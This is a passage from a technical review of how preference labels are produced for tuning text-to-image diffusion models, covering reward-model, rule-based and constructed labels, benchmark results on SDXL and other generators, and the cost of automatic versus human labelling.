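| B over D | 2 and 4 | agree | 0.093 |
| A over B | 1 and 2 | split | 0.072 |
| B over C | 2 and 3 | split | 0.043 |
| C over D | 3 and 4 | split | 0.010 |

The pair A over D has about 40 times the weight of C over D. The weight increases with the differences in win share and discount, and both are larger for images further apart in the ranking. The discount also gives more weight to pairs nearer the top. A over C has nearly three times the weight of B over D, although the two pairs have the same gaps in win share and rank.

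Weighting distant pairs more heavily makes sense because mistakes on them do more harm and their labels are more likely to be right. If the generator learns to make images like D more readily than images like A, its output gets much worse, whereas confusing C with D does little harm. In this example, the scorers agree on only half of the pairs, but those pairs carry about 85% of the total weight.

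*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* also trains on a whole ranking, but uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. This model treats the ranking as a series of choices: A as the best of four, then B as the best of the remaining three, then C over D. The paper's rankings come from users' feedback.

### Labellers compared on SDXL

Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL with several kinds of label and tested the tuned models on DPG-Bench, a set of long prompts averaging 67 words. A visual question answering model answers questions about each image drawn from its prompt, and the prompt-following score is the percentage of correct answers. Another model, Q-Align, rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

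| Training | Prompt-following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned SDXL) | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| DPO, human labels (Pick-a-Pic v2) | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| DPO, one reward model (HPS v2.1) | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, five scorers | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, five scorers | 79.26 | 0.81 |

Going from one scorer to five improved prompt-following by 0.80 points but slightly lowered visual quality. RankDPO improved on ordinary DPO by 0.42 points, and weighting pairs by gain alone, without the rank discount, produced 0.31 of those points. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so differences this small may not be reliable.

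The human labels scored lower than either set of reward-model labels, but this doesn't show that people are worse labellers. Most of Pick-a-Pic v2's images come from older generators, at 512 to 768 pixels, while Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL at 1,024. The training probably differed too, because the human-label score is identical to that of DPO-SDXL, an existing model. According to the paper, DPO-SDXL used a million training images and 30 days of processor time, compared with 240,000 images and six days for RankDPO. Karthik and colleagues attribute the result to image quality. Comparing the labellers alone would require people to label Syn-Pic's images, or the reward models to relabel Pick-a-Pic's.

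In a study with 450 DPG-Bench prompts, people preferred the RankDPO images overall to those from both untuned SDXL and DPO-SDXL. On GenEval, which mostly uses object detectors to check images against short prompts, SDXL's average score rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Its counting score rose from 0.39 to 0.46, but the five scorers' labels did not improve its placement of objects, which went from 0.15 to 0.14. The RankDPO paper also reports DPG-Bench results measured by VQAScore, which is one of the five scorers that labelled the training data. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) avoids this overlap by not computing win rates with the scorer that selected its training images.

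Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, already tuned on human preferences, improved less. Its prompt-following score rose from 85.54 to 86.78 and its visual quality score from 0.67 to 0.68.

### How much the images contribute

Random labels raised SDXL's prompt-following score by 1.01 points, about a quarter of the 4.19 points that DPO gained with the five scorers. Because random labels contain no information about which image is better, SDXL probably improved from training on images by other, often newer generators.

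However, the DPO loss gives little reason to expect this gain. With random labels, training raises the denoising error on any kind of image as often as it lowers it, so the effects should largely cancel. Karthik and colleagues don't explain the gain, and some of it could be chance.

The result from ordinary fine-tuning is easier to interpret. Training SDXL only on the preferred image of each pair gave a prompt-following score of 76.56, almost as high as DPO achieved with human labels on the older images. Good examples therefore account for part of the improvement.

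Karthik and colleagues also built a version of the dataset from SDXL images alone, varying only the starting noise. Training SDXL on this version with RankDPO raised its prompt-following score to 78.40 and achieved about four fifths of the gain made with four generators. Since this version contained no images from a better model, most of that gain must come from the labels. Visual quality rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.81 for the four-generator version.

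This difference probably arises because one generator's attempts at a complicated prompt often vary in what they get right, so the scorers can pick out the more accurate ones. The attempts vary much less in style and finish, and a labeller can't select for a visual quality that none of the images has. A developer who mainly wants better prompt-following can therefore use the model's own images, but making its output more attractive seems to require images from other generators.

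The Syn-Pic experiments did not include a run with random labels on SDXL images alone, which would show whether the 1.01-point gain depends on the other generators. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They trained two inpainting models on randomly labelled pairs of the models' own images, and both models then scored slightly lower than before on both benchmarks. This fits the idea that the other generators' images explain the gain in Syn-Pic, although the task and training settings were different.

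### Newer reward models as labellers

HPSv3 (2025) is built on a vision-language model and trained on more recent images than PickScore or HPS v2. When Ma and colleagues used it as the reward for tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, they saw less reward hacking (training that raises the score without improving the images) than with three older reward models. This makes HPSv3 an obvious candidate for labelling pairs.

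Shen and colleagues tested it as a labeller. For each prompt and masked picture, they generated 16 results with the model they wanted to tune, then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They repeated this with nine scorers and an average of all nine, using the same pool of candidates and the same training settings each time. This isolates the effect of the labeller far better than the Syn-Pic comparison with human labels. GPT-4 then rated the tuned models out of 100 for looks, structure and match to the prompt. These are its ratings on one benchmark, BrushBench:

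| Labeller | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 79.39 | 83.94 |
| Random | 79.18 | 83.52 |
| VQAScore | 78.88 | 83.85 |
| PickScore | 82.73 | 84.19 |
| HPS v2 | 79.91 | 84.70 |
| HPSv3 | 80.62 | 84.62 |
| Average rank of all nine | 82.17 | 84.63 |

PickScore worked best for BrushNet because PickScore tends to favour muted images and BrushNet's are already vivid. HPS v2, which tends to favour bright, detailed images, suited the plainer output of FLUX.1 Fill. HPSv3 was not the best labeller for either model. The differences among the top three labellers for FLUX.1 Fill are too small to matter, since GPT-4's ratings of the same model typically vary by a few tenths of a point.

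For both models, averaging the ranks worked almost as well as the best single scorer. Its main benefit is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which scorer suits the generator.

Adding more scorers doesn't always help, though. When Yuan and colleagues removed VQAScore from the average, GPT-4's rating of the tuned FLUX.1 Fill rose from 87.61 to 88.97. (Both figures come from runs with better training settings than those in the table.) BrushNet's rating rose from 83.05 to 83.66, which is within the variation between ratings. VQAScore may be more useful as one of Syn-Pic's five scorers, because DPG-Bench tests how well images follow long prompts, whereas only 30 of the 100 points in GPT-4's rating were for matching the prompt.

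*Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using newer scorers in building a complete text-to-image model. The developers filtered a pool of images with several automatic scorers, including HPSv3, and kept those that looked good and matched their prompts reasonably well. For each selected prompt, they paired an image from the pool with one their own model had just generated, and labelled the higher-scoring image as preferred. Every pair therefore includes an image that shows the model's current ability, but the pool image probably wins most of the time because it has already passed a quality filter.

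Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, put more effort into the images. They built a million pairs at 1,024 pixels with recent generators such as Qwen-Image and HiDream-I1, divided equally among aesthetics, match to the prompt, text rendering, portraits and composition. They labelled the pairs with several vision-language models instead of a dedicated reward model. They argue that older datasets hold back training because the preferred image in a pair is often better in one respect and worse in another. Their categories are meant to provide a clearer and more balanced signal.

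## Labelling by rule and by construction

A developer can also choose a label by applying a stated test, such as whether an image contains the requested number of apples. The test requires a model that can find apples, but the question is narrow and people usually agree on the answer. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), two researchers judged whether each of 100 generated images was correct for its prompt and agreed on 98. Xu and colleagues' annotators, who chose the better image overall, agreed on only about 65% of pairs. A label by construction needs no test, because the developer knows in advance which image should lose.

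### Turning a prompt into checks

The prompt "three red apples left of a blue cup" contains five requirements. There must be three apples and one cup, the apples must be red, the cup must be blue, and the apples must be to the left of the cup.

An object detector can help check all five. It draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a name and a confidence score. A program discards the boxes below a confidence threshold and counts the rest. To check colours, it cuts out each box and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to find the best-fitting colour word. To check positions, it compares where the boxes are. GenEval works this way, and Bhatnagar applied its rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector that can search for any named object.

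Visual question answering checks an image with questions such as "How many apples are there?" and "Is the cup blue?" instead of boxes. Questions can cover things that are hard to put a box around, such as the weather. GenEval's prompts follow templates, so a program can derive the checks from them. When prompts are worded freely, a language model usually writes the questions, and it may leave out a requirement or add one that the prompt doesn't contain.

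To check written words, a text reader transcribes them from the image and a program compares the result with the requested text. If a sign should say "OPEN LATE" and the reader returns "OPEN LATF", one of the nine characters (counting the space) is wrong. The program can fail the image or give it a score of 8/9.

### From checks to a label

Here are the results for four invented images of the apples and cup:

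| Image | Three apples | One cup | Apples red | Cup blue | Apples on left | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything correct | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| B: four apples | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| C: white cup | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| D: two green apples, right of the cup | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |

A beats each of the others. In the remaining three pairs, both images fail, and the label depends on the rule. If an image must pass every check, B, C and D are equally wrong and these pairs get no label. If the program counts passed checks, B and C tie, and both beat D.

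B over D is a reasonable label, since B is closer to the prompt. But DPO would train the generator towards a picture with four apples, and neither image in the pair has three. *OSPO* calls a pair ambiguous if both images pass and fail exactly the same questions. B and C are not ambiguous by that definition, because they fail different checks, but the checks give no reason to prefer either.

Requiring the winner to pass every check avoids rewarding mistakes, but it removes many of the prompts the generator most needs to learn. Bhatnagar had people look through up to eight images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They found a correct image for 79% of all prompts, but for only 52% of those that specified a position.

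Counting checks also has a problem, because some checks depend on others. If the cup is missing, the checks for its colour and for the apples' position relative to it usually fail too. An image of three perfect red apples without a cup would then pass two checks, the same number as D.

### AGFSync

An, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AGFSync*, built a complete pipeline around such questions and combined them with two trained scorers:

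1. GPT-3.5 wrote 45,800 prompts in 12 categories, such as animals, food and transport, guided by five handmade examples per category.
2. Gemini Pro turned each prompt into questions to which the correct answer is always "yes", and checked them for ambiguity and relevance.
3. The diffusion model generated eight candidates per prompt. Besides changing the starting noise, the program added a little noise to the encoded prompt to make the images more varied.
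4. BLIP-2, a visual question answering model, answered the questions about each image. CLIP scored the overall match to the prompt, and a model called VILA scored aesthetics.
5. The program combined the scores and kept the best and worst candidates as the preference pair.
6. DPO tuned the generator on these pairs for 1,000 steps.

With all three scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

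$$S = 0.35\,s_{\text{VQA}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{aesthetic}}$$

where $s_{\text{VQA}}$ is the percentage of questions answered "yes". CLIP has the largest weight, but the questions probably decide most pairs in which the answers differ. With five questions, one wrong answer costs 20 points on $s_{\text{VQA}}$ and so 7 points on $S$. An image would need a CLIP score almost 13 points higher to make up for that, and the average CLIP score in the paper's tests is only about 27.

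The selection has no minimum score, so if all eight images get the apples wrong, the least wrong one still becomes the preferred image. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring images does at least avoid most near-ties.

An and colleagues tested three generators on TIFA, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts with questions about each:

| Generator | Questions, before | Questions, after | Aesthetics, before | Aesthetics, after |
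|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 44.6 | 47.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| SDXL | 82.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 65.2 |

The improvements are consistent but modest. BLIP-2 answered the questions in both the labelling and this test, so some of the gain may come from images that suit BLIP-2 rather than from better prompt-following.

GPT-4 Vision, which was not used for the labelling, chose the tuned models' images overall in 62% to 68% of comparisons with the originals. To check its choices, 58 graduate students compared nine pairs of images and agreed with it on overall preference 78% of the time. GPT-4 Vision had chosen AGFSync's image in all nine pairs, so the check doesn't measure how often it wrongly chose the original.

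The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on labels from each score separately. Labels from the questions alone raised the question score only from 77.1 to 77.4 and lowered the aesthetic score from 48.0 to 45.7. An ugly image can still score well on the questions if it contains the right things, so selecting by them can make images less attractive. Using all three scores gave the best result on every measure. Labels from PickScore alone raised the question score to 78.0, more than labels from the questions did, although each result appears to come from a single run.

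### Where the checks fail

Suppose an image shows three apples. The detector finds two with confidences of 0.95 and 0.91, and a third, half hidden by a leaf, at 0.62. It also mistakes a reflection in the cup for an apple, at 0.35. The program counts two apples with a threshold of 0.9, three with 0.5 and four with 0.3, so the image passes only at 0.5.

Bhatnagar set the detector's two thresholds using 240 hand-labelled images. Both the detector and the question-answering model, Qwen3-VL-8B, counted accurately up to five objects but not six or seven. The two models were also tested on 58 everyday objects that had enough real photographs. Six objects failed because at least one model found them in fewer than 80% of their photographs.

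The study's main purpose was to compare two ways of getting correct images. One was to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, with GenEval's detector supplying the reward. The other was to generate 16 images with the untuned model and have a vision-language model pick one. For each of 398 prompts, people judged one image from each method without knowing which was which. Their verdicts also show how often the two automatic judges were wrong:

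| Images that passed | Picked from 16 | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: correct images | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Detector: wrong images | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Question answering: correct images | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Question answering: wrong images | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The detector rejected about a fifth of the correct picked images, but only a tenth of the correct images from the tuned model. Most of this difference came from prompts with colours. The detector uses the same CLIP colour classifier as the reward used to tune the model, but replacing the classifier did not remove the difference.

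The question-answering model rarely rejected a correct image, but it accepted more than a third of the picked images that were wrong. Bhatnagar attributes this to the selection, because a vision-language model had already picked each of these images over 15 others, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that such models miss. Two other vision-language judges, one four times as large, made the same kind of error. AGFSync's winners may have this problem too, since BLIP-2 helps choose each one from eight candidates.

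These errors changed the study's conclusion. People found the picked images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the tuned model's images. With the detector as the judge, the gap was 10.8 points, while with the question-answering model, the picked images were 0.5 points ahead. Requiring an image to pass both judges reduced the number of wrong images accepted, but the gap was still 10.1 points.

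The error rates for picked images also allow a rough estimate of how preference pairs would be labelled. The estimate assumes that the judge's errors on two images are independent, and that a pair gets a label only when one image passes and the other fails. For a correct image paired with a wrong one, the detector would give the right label about 68% of the time, the reverse label 3% of the time, and no label otherwise. But it would also label about a third of the pairs in which both images are correct. The question-answering model would label only about 10% of such pairs, but 45% of the pairs in which both images are wrong.

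So an all-or-nothing rule seldom ranks a wrong image above a correct one. It more often labels two images as differing in correctness when people see no difference. Two images for the same prompt often share whatever causes the judge's errors, which would make these false differences less common than the calculation suggests.

There is less evidence on text recognition. Bhatnagar used PaddleOCR, a text reader, to pick images for 200 prompts that asked for written words. The best of about six images from an untuned model matched a single image from a model tuned with text recognition as its reward. The only judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, which read each image without seeing the requested text. This result suggests that PaddleOCR can find the better-spelled images, but it doesn't measure how often PaddleOCR's choices match human judgments.

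Even a perfect detector would miss much of what people care about. An image of three melted-looking apples under harsh light can pass all five checks. A prompt's wording can also be ambiguous, since "left of a man" might mean the viewer's left or the man's.

### InstructEngine

Contrasting prompts can supply labels without a count or a threshold. In their abstract, Lu and colleagues credit large multimodal models and "human-defined rules" for their dataset, InstructEngine. The paper doesn't list these rules separately, but people shaped the prompts through a fixed set of topics and contrasts.

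The researchers began by sorting 1,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts by hand into six themes. GPT-4o expanded these to 40 themes (20 according to the paper's introduction) and divided each into 20 subtopics, while people reviewed the results and merged duplicates. GPT-4o then listed 15,000 things belonging to the 800 subtopics, such as swimming pools under sports architecture, and wrote pairs of prompts about them. Each pair used one of three contrasts:

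- Content, such as one model wearing a necklace and earrings or several models without accessories.
- Realism, such as an ordinary swimming pool or one smaller than a bathtub.
- Aesthetics, such as a sea of vibrant flowers or one of grey, lifeless blooms.

For each prompt, BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, was used to select the best match from eight SDXL images. Filtering with GPT-4o then reduced the 26,430 prompt pairs to 24,716, each with two images.

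Each of these samples gives two labels. Image $x_1$ should win for its own prompt $c_1$, and $x_2$ should win for $c_2$. With $s(x, c)$ as the change in denoising error for image $x$ under prompt $c$, the training loss combines them:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x_1,c_1) - s(x_2,c_1) + s(x_2,c_2) - s(x_1,c_2)\,]\big)$$

(The printed formula repeats one term where this one has $s(x_1,c_2)$, apparently by mistake.) Each image is preferred under one prompt and rejected under the other. If training makes $x_1$ easier to denoise by the same amount under both prompts, the two changes cancel. The generator therefore has to learn which image goes with which prompt, because favouring the more attractive image does not help.

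This also means the flower example teaches the generator to draw vibrant flowers for one prompt and lifeless ones for the other, rather than to prefer vibrant flowers.

The labels are correct only if each image fits its own prompt better than the other prompt's image does. That is not the case if SDXL leaves out the unusual detail and draws an ordinary pool both times. The filtering is meant to catch such cases and seems to help. When the researchers chose randomly among the eight images instead of using the best match, the tuned SDXL's ImageReward score fell from 0.872 to 0.822.

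On DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, InstructEngine raised the average of six automatic scores by 10.53% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.30% for SDXL. These percentages are hard to interpret because the average mixes scores on very different scales. One of the six, ImageReward, accounts for about four fifths of the first gain and two thirds of the second. In a more useful test, ten people compared InstructEngine's SDXL images with those from the untuned model and three other tuning methods. InstructEngine won more than half of the comparisons with each.

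The training method also mattered. Ordinary DPO on the same data, without linking the two prompts, reached an ImageReward score of only 0.728, compared with 0.610 for untuned SDXL.

### Deliberately worse images

A more direct approach is to start with a good image and create the losing one during training. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this either by reducing the winner's quality or by breaking its match with the prompt. Their simplest method is to use another image chosen at random from the training set, which, unlike the original, usually doesn't fit the prompt.

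*SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on the same method, compares several kinds of losing image on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores below are for Pick-a-Pic prompts, multiplied by 100:

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.57 | −14.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners | 21.10 | 45.03 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 20.91 | 4.13 |
| Loser: blurred winner | 20.80 | 4.26 |
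| Loser: winner with two squares swapped | 20.85 | 24.21 |
| Loser: random training image | 21.23 | 71.00 |

Blurring and swapping squares to make the losing images gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no losing images. The labels were almost certainly right, but a generator seldom makes a picture with two squares swapped, so learning to avoid one helps little. Peng and colleagues conclude that severe degradation harms this kind of training.

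The random images worked much better, but people had still chosen the winners, which were the preferred images from each pair in Pick-a-Pic v2. The experiment therefore shows only that the images people rejected weren't needed.

Both constructions can give false labels. If a prompt asks for a soft, blurry photograph, the blurred version may be the better image. The preprint's sample prompts include "a photo of a woman", which many other training images would match, some of them better than the image labelled the winner.

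### The generator's own images as losers

In self-play, the winning image comes from the training data, and the losing image comes from an earlier copy of the generator given the same caption. The procedure can then repeat with the newly tuned copy.

Self-play labels the generator's own images as worse than the training images, which assumes that the training images are better than anything the generator makes. That was doubtful for SDXL and Pick-a-Pic v2, whose images came from SDXL and older models. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the preferred images alone, its ImageReward score fell from 50.62 to 30.89, so labelling SDXL's own images as worse would often have been wrong. The assumption also becomes less reliable as self-play succeeds, because the generator's images get closer to the training images. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference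 Optimization* (2024) addresses this by switching from DPO to ordinary fine-tuning so that training reflects the samples' actual quality.

Good labels don't guarantee good results either. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images from DALL·E 3, a stronger generator, then applied DPO with the DALL·E 3 images as winners and the fine-tuned model's own images as losers. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the original on HPS v2 for 76% of the HPD v2 test prompts before DPO, but for only 55% afterwards.

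### Altered prompts instead of second images

Xian and colleagues' main method keeps a single image and compares two prompts. One is the image's real caption $c^w$, and the other is an altered version $c^l$, written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The alterations change objects or their number, their appearance, their arrangement, or the setting. Changing "inside" to "outside" is one example. The loss has the same form as DPO, with the prompts in place of the images:

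$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x, c^w) - s(x, c^l)\,]\big)$$

The generator is trained to denoise the image better with the real caption than with the altered one. Used directly, this loss made the generator's images worse after several hundred steps. The researchers therefore capped $s(x, c^l)$, so that beyond the cap, denoising the image worse with the altered caption no longer reduces the loss.

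The method assumes that the altered caption describes the image less well, but this can fail because the instructions also let Gemini add descriptive details that may already be visible in the image. If "a wolf howling in a forest" becomes "a grey wolf howling in a forest" and the wolf is grey, the supposedly worse caption is more accurate. Changing left and right is also risky because captions often leave the viewpoint unclear. One version of the method did slightly better on three of four scores when it left out spatial changes.

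After the initial fine-tuning, ImageReward scored the tuned model higher than the original on 76% of HPD v2 test prompts. Training the fine-tuned model further with the altered captions raised this share to 82%, while training it with DPO, using images generated from the altered captions as losers, lowered it to 70%. These figures come from scoring models, not people, and most of the improvement over the original came from the initial fine-tuning.

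Lu and colleagues got the opposite result. When they added comparisons of two prompts for one image to InstructEngine, SDXL's ImageReward score dropped to 0.160, far below the untuned model's 0.610. They suggest that the two prompts looked too similar once encoded, and that learning to tell captions apart may not help a model generate images. They describe no limit like the one Xian and colleagues needed, which may also explain the difference.

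## What automatic labelling costs compared with human labelling

The best-known comparison comes from Karthik and colleagues, who put the cost of collecting Pick-a-Pic v2 at about $50,000 and the cost of a synthetic dataset of similar scale at about $200. Their appendix gives the breakdown:

| | Pick-a-Pic v2 (human labels) | Syn-Pic (reward-model labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,025,015 | 232,000 |
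| Cost of generating images | not counted | $185.60 |
| Cost of labelling | $47,950 | under $20 |
| Total | $47,950 | under $205.60 |

*FestDPO* counts 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, which puts the cost of the human labels at 5.6 cents per pair. Syn-Pic has four images for each of 58,000 prompts, which make 348,000 pairs at about 0.06 cents each. A human-labelled pair therefore costs about 95 times as much. Syn-Pic has only about 40% as many pairs, but the price per pair accounts for that difference.

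The gap is much wider for labelling alone, where Syn-Pic's five scorers cost less than 0.006 cents per pair. Generating the images makes up about nine tenths of Syn-Pic's total cost. The table doesn't include image generation for Pick-a-Pic v2, but it would add only about $820 at Syn-Pic's rate of 0.08 cents per image.

### Checking the two totals

Nobody actually paid $47,950 for Pick-a-Pic's labels. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media, and these people labelled images while using a free application. Karthik and colleagues estimated what the labels would have cost by multiplying 959,000 preferences by five cents. (*FestDPO*'s lower count probably leaves out ties.)

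The five-cent figure comes from *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023), in which workers were paid that amount for rating a single image on how real it looked and how well it matched the text, rather than for comparing two images. Comparing two images this way takes two ratings, which cost ten cents. However, many of Pick-a-Pic's images appear in more than one pair, so rating every image once would cost about $51,000, close to the original estimate. Collecting three ratings per image, as Otani and colleagues did, would cost about $154,000.

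Computing time provides a check on the $200. Karthik and colleagues report that generating and labelling the images took 10 days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is 240 hours, so their total implies a price of about 86 cents per hour. At that price, $20 buys about 23 hours of labelling, or just under five hours for each scorer, which fits their report that each needed a few hours.

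The figures are therefore consistent, but they depend on cheap processors. Syn-Pic would cost $480 at $2 per hour and $960 at $4 per hour. Even $960 is only 0.28 cents per pair, about a twentieth of the estimate for human labelling.

### What crowd workers cost

Other researchers who hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, paid quite different amounts. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes the task closest to labelling a preference pair, in which workers in the United States compared two images on how realistic they were and how well they matched the prompt. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) reports a price for a single multiple-choice question, and *GenEval* (2023) reports one for a longer series of questions about one image.

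| Source | Task | Cost per worker | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* | One question about an image | 2 cents | about 4.5 seconds, from the hourly wage |
| Otani and colleagues | Two ratings of one image | 5 cents | 18 seconds |
| *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* | Two comparisons of one pair | 15 cents | 20 to 40 seconds |
| *GenEval* | A series of questions about one image | 60 cents, including fees | 1 to 2 minutes |

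The price of human labelling varies mostly with how long the task takes, since hourly wages only range from about $10 to $18. These prices date from 2023 and 2024 but are easy to recalculate for a different wage. At $20 per hour, a 30-second comparison would cost about 17 cents.

The cost per pair depends as much on the number of annotators as on the price per judgement. HPDv3 used 9 to 19 annotators for many of its pairs, which would cost between 45 cents and $2.85 per pair at 5 to 15 cents per judgement.

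Careful human labelling also costs more. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues compared workers screened only for age and experience with workers who had Amazon's "Masters" status. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For ratings of realism, the first group reached 0.11 and typically spent 12 seconds per task, while the Masters reached 0.53 and spent 25 seconds. At equal hourly pay, the Masters' more consistent ratings would cost about twice as much.

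Human labelling is also slower. Otani and colleagues needed 30 hours to collect 15,000 annotations from 148 workers. At that rate, 959,000 human judgements would take about 80 days. Eight A100s could generate and label all 232,000 of Syn-Pic's images in 30 hours.

### What multimodal language models cost

Karthik and colleagues estimated in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost over $450 just to process Syn-Pic's images. That is about 0.13 cents per pair, over 20 times the cost of labelling with the five reward models but about a fortieth of the estimate for human labelling.

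The price depends heavily on how many times each image is read. If the $450 covers reading each image once, asking about all six pairs separately would triple it to $1,350, because each image belongs to three pairs. VisionPrefer puts all four images in one request but makes a separate request for each of four aspects, which would raise the price to $1,800.

Wu and colleagues give a labelling time for VisionPrefer but no total cost in dollars. They used two API accounts (an API lets a program send requests to a model) for about 15 days. Each account could handle about 10,000 requests per day, which allows about 300,000 requests in total. But rating the images for 179,000 prompts on four aspects takes 716,000 requests, or about 36 days at the stated rate.

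The final version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS conference, doesn't resolve this difference. It confirms that the researchers called GPT-4 Vision separately for each aspect. One request per prompt covering all four aspects would have taken only nine days. The accounts may have handled more requests than stated, or GPT-4 Vision may have rated only some of the images. It could have covered 75,000 prompts in 300,000 requests, giving 1.8 million comparisons if each aspect counts separately. Removing ties might then leave roughly the reported 1.2 million, though the paper doesn't describe the calculation. Wu and colleagues' earlier version also gives the number of prompts as 179,000 in one place and 613,000 in another.

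More recent prices are available for text models. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used rates from July 2026 for Qwen-3-32B, an open language model. The provider charged 29 cents per million tokens read and 59 cents per million tokens written. (Tokens are the pieces of words in which language models process text.)

If a multimodal model had these same rates and used 1,000 tokens for each image, 300 for the instructions and 200 for its answer, labelling a pair of images would cost roughly 0.08 cents. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 200-token answer, it would cost about 0.18 cents. Such figures go out of date quickly. By the time Banerjee and colleagues published their paper, the provider's price page no longer listed the models they had used.

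Labelling by construction can cost even less. Peng and colleagues used a random training image as the losing image, which requires neither a labeller nor a newly generated image.

### Costs that the price per pair leaves out

Syn-Pic's $200 cost does not include the human judgements used to train its scorers. PickScore was trained on 583,747 Pick-a-Pic examples, ImageReward on about 137,000 pairs and HPS v2 on 645,000 choices. MPS was trained on a dataset of about 918,000 pairs, each scored by three annotators. At five cents each, these 4.1 million judgements would cost about $206,000, roughly a thousand times as much as Syn-Pic. This estimate is crude, partly because some annotators ranked several images at once, which produced several pairs from a single task.

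Developers can reuse these scorers, so the $200 is a fair estimate of what one more dataset costs, but not of what it costs to build a labelling system from scratch.

Image generation can also cost far more per pair than it did for Syn-Pic, which used all six pairs from every four images. An and colleagues generated eight candidates for each pair and kept only the best and the worst. At Syn-Pic's rate of 0.08 cents per image, each pair would cost 0.64 cents, over ten times Syn-Pic's total price per pair. A larger generator would raise the cost further.

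Developers also need people to check whether the automatic labels are any good. If three workers each compared 1,000 pairs at 15 cents per comparison, the check would cost $450, over twice as much as Syn-Pic itself.

Keeping a reward model up to date with new generators can require new human data. *HPSv3++* started with about 309,000 human-labelled pairs from a recent generator. At one judgement per pair and 5 to 15 cents per judgement, labelling them would cost roughly $15,000 to $46,000.

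### What the same budget buys

A low price per pair is only useful if the pairs improve the model. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by spending equal amounts on human and synthetic preference data, but only for text. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and summarise Reddit posts, first fine-tuning each model on the preferred answers and then applying DPO.

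To make the synthetic data, one language model wrote prompts and pairs of answers, and another chose the better answer. A helpfulness pair cost about 1 cent and a summary pair 1.9 cents. The researchers priced human examples at $1.30 each, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. A third language model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

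At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more sometimes made the results worse. For example, the Olmo-3-7B model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

The researchers also tested 10,000 examples of human data, which cost $13,000. Training on these examples beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. It did not beat the best synthetic result for any model on summaries, where Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

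These results may not carry over to images, mainly because human labels cost much less for images than for text. The $1.30 figure comes from a 2022 project in which workers held whole conversations with a language model, whereas comparing two images costs about 5 to 15 cents. If the text examples had cost ten cents each, the 10,000 that did so well on helpfulness would have cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. Banerjee and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on the human price, but only for prices between $1.00 and $1.60.

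For images, $1,000 would buy roughly 7,000 to 20,000 human judgements. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on 10,000 human pairs improved the generator only slightly, while 100,000 pairs produced most of the benefit of the full dataset. Labelling 100,000 pairs would cost $5,000 to $15,000 with one judgement per pair. Human labels for images are expensive compared with reward-model labels, but a modest research budget can cover a useful number of them.

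The costs of the two synthetic datasets also broke down differently. Banerjee and colleagues had the judge evaluate each pair 32 times and took the majority vote, so labelling made up over 98% of the cost for helpfulness. A single judgement would have cut the price from 1 cent to about 0.05 cents. Most of Syn-Pic's cost came from images, so a cheaper labeller would hardly reduce its total.

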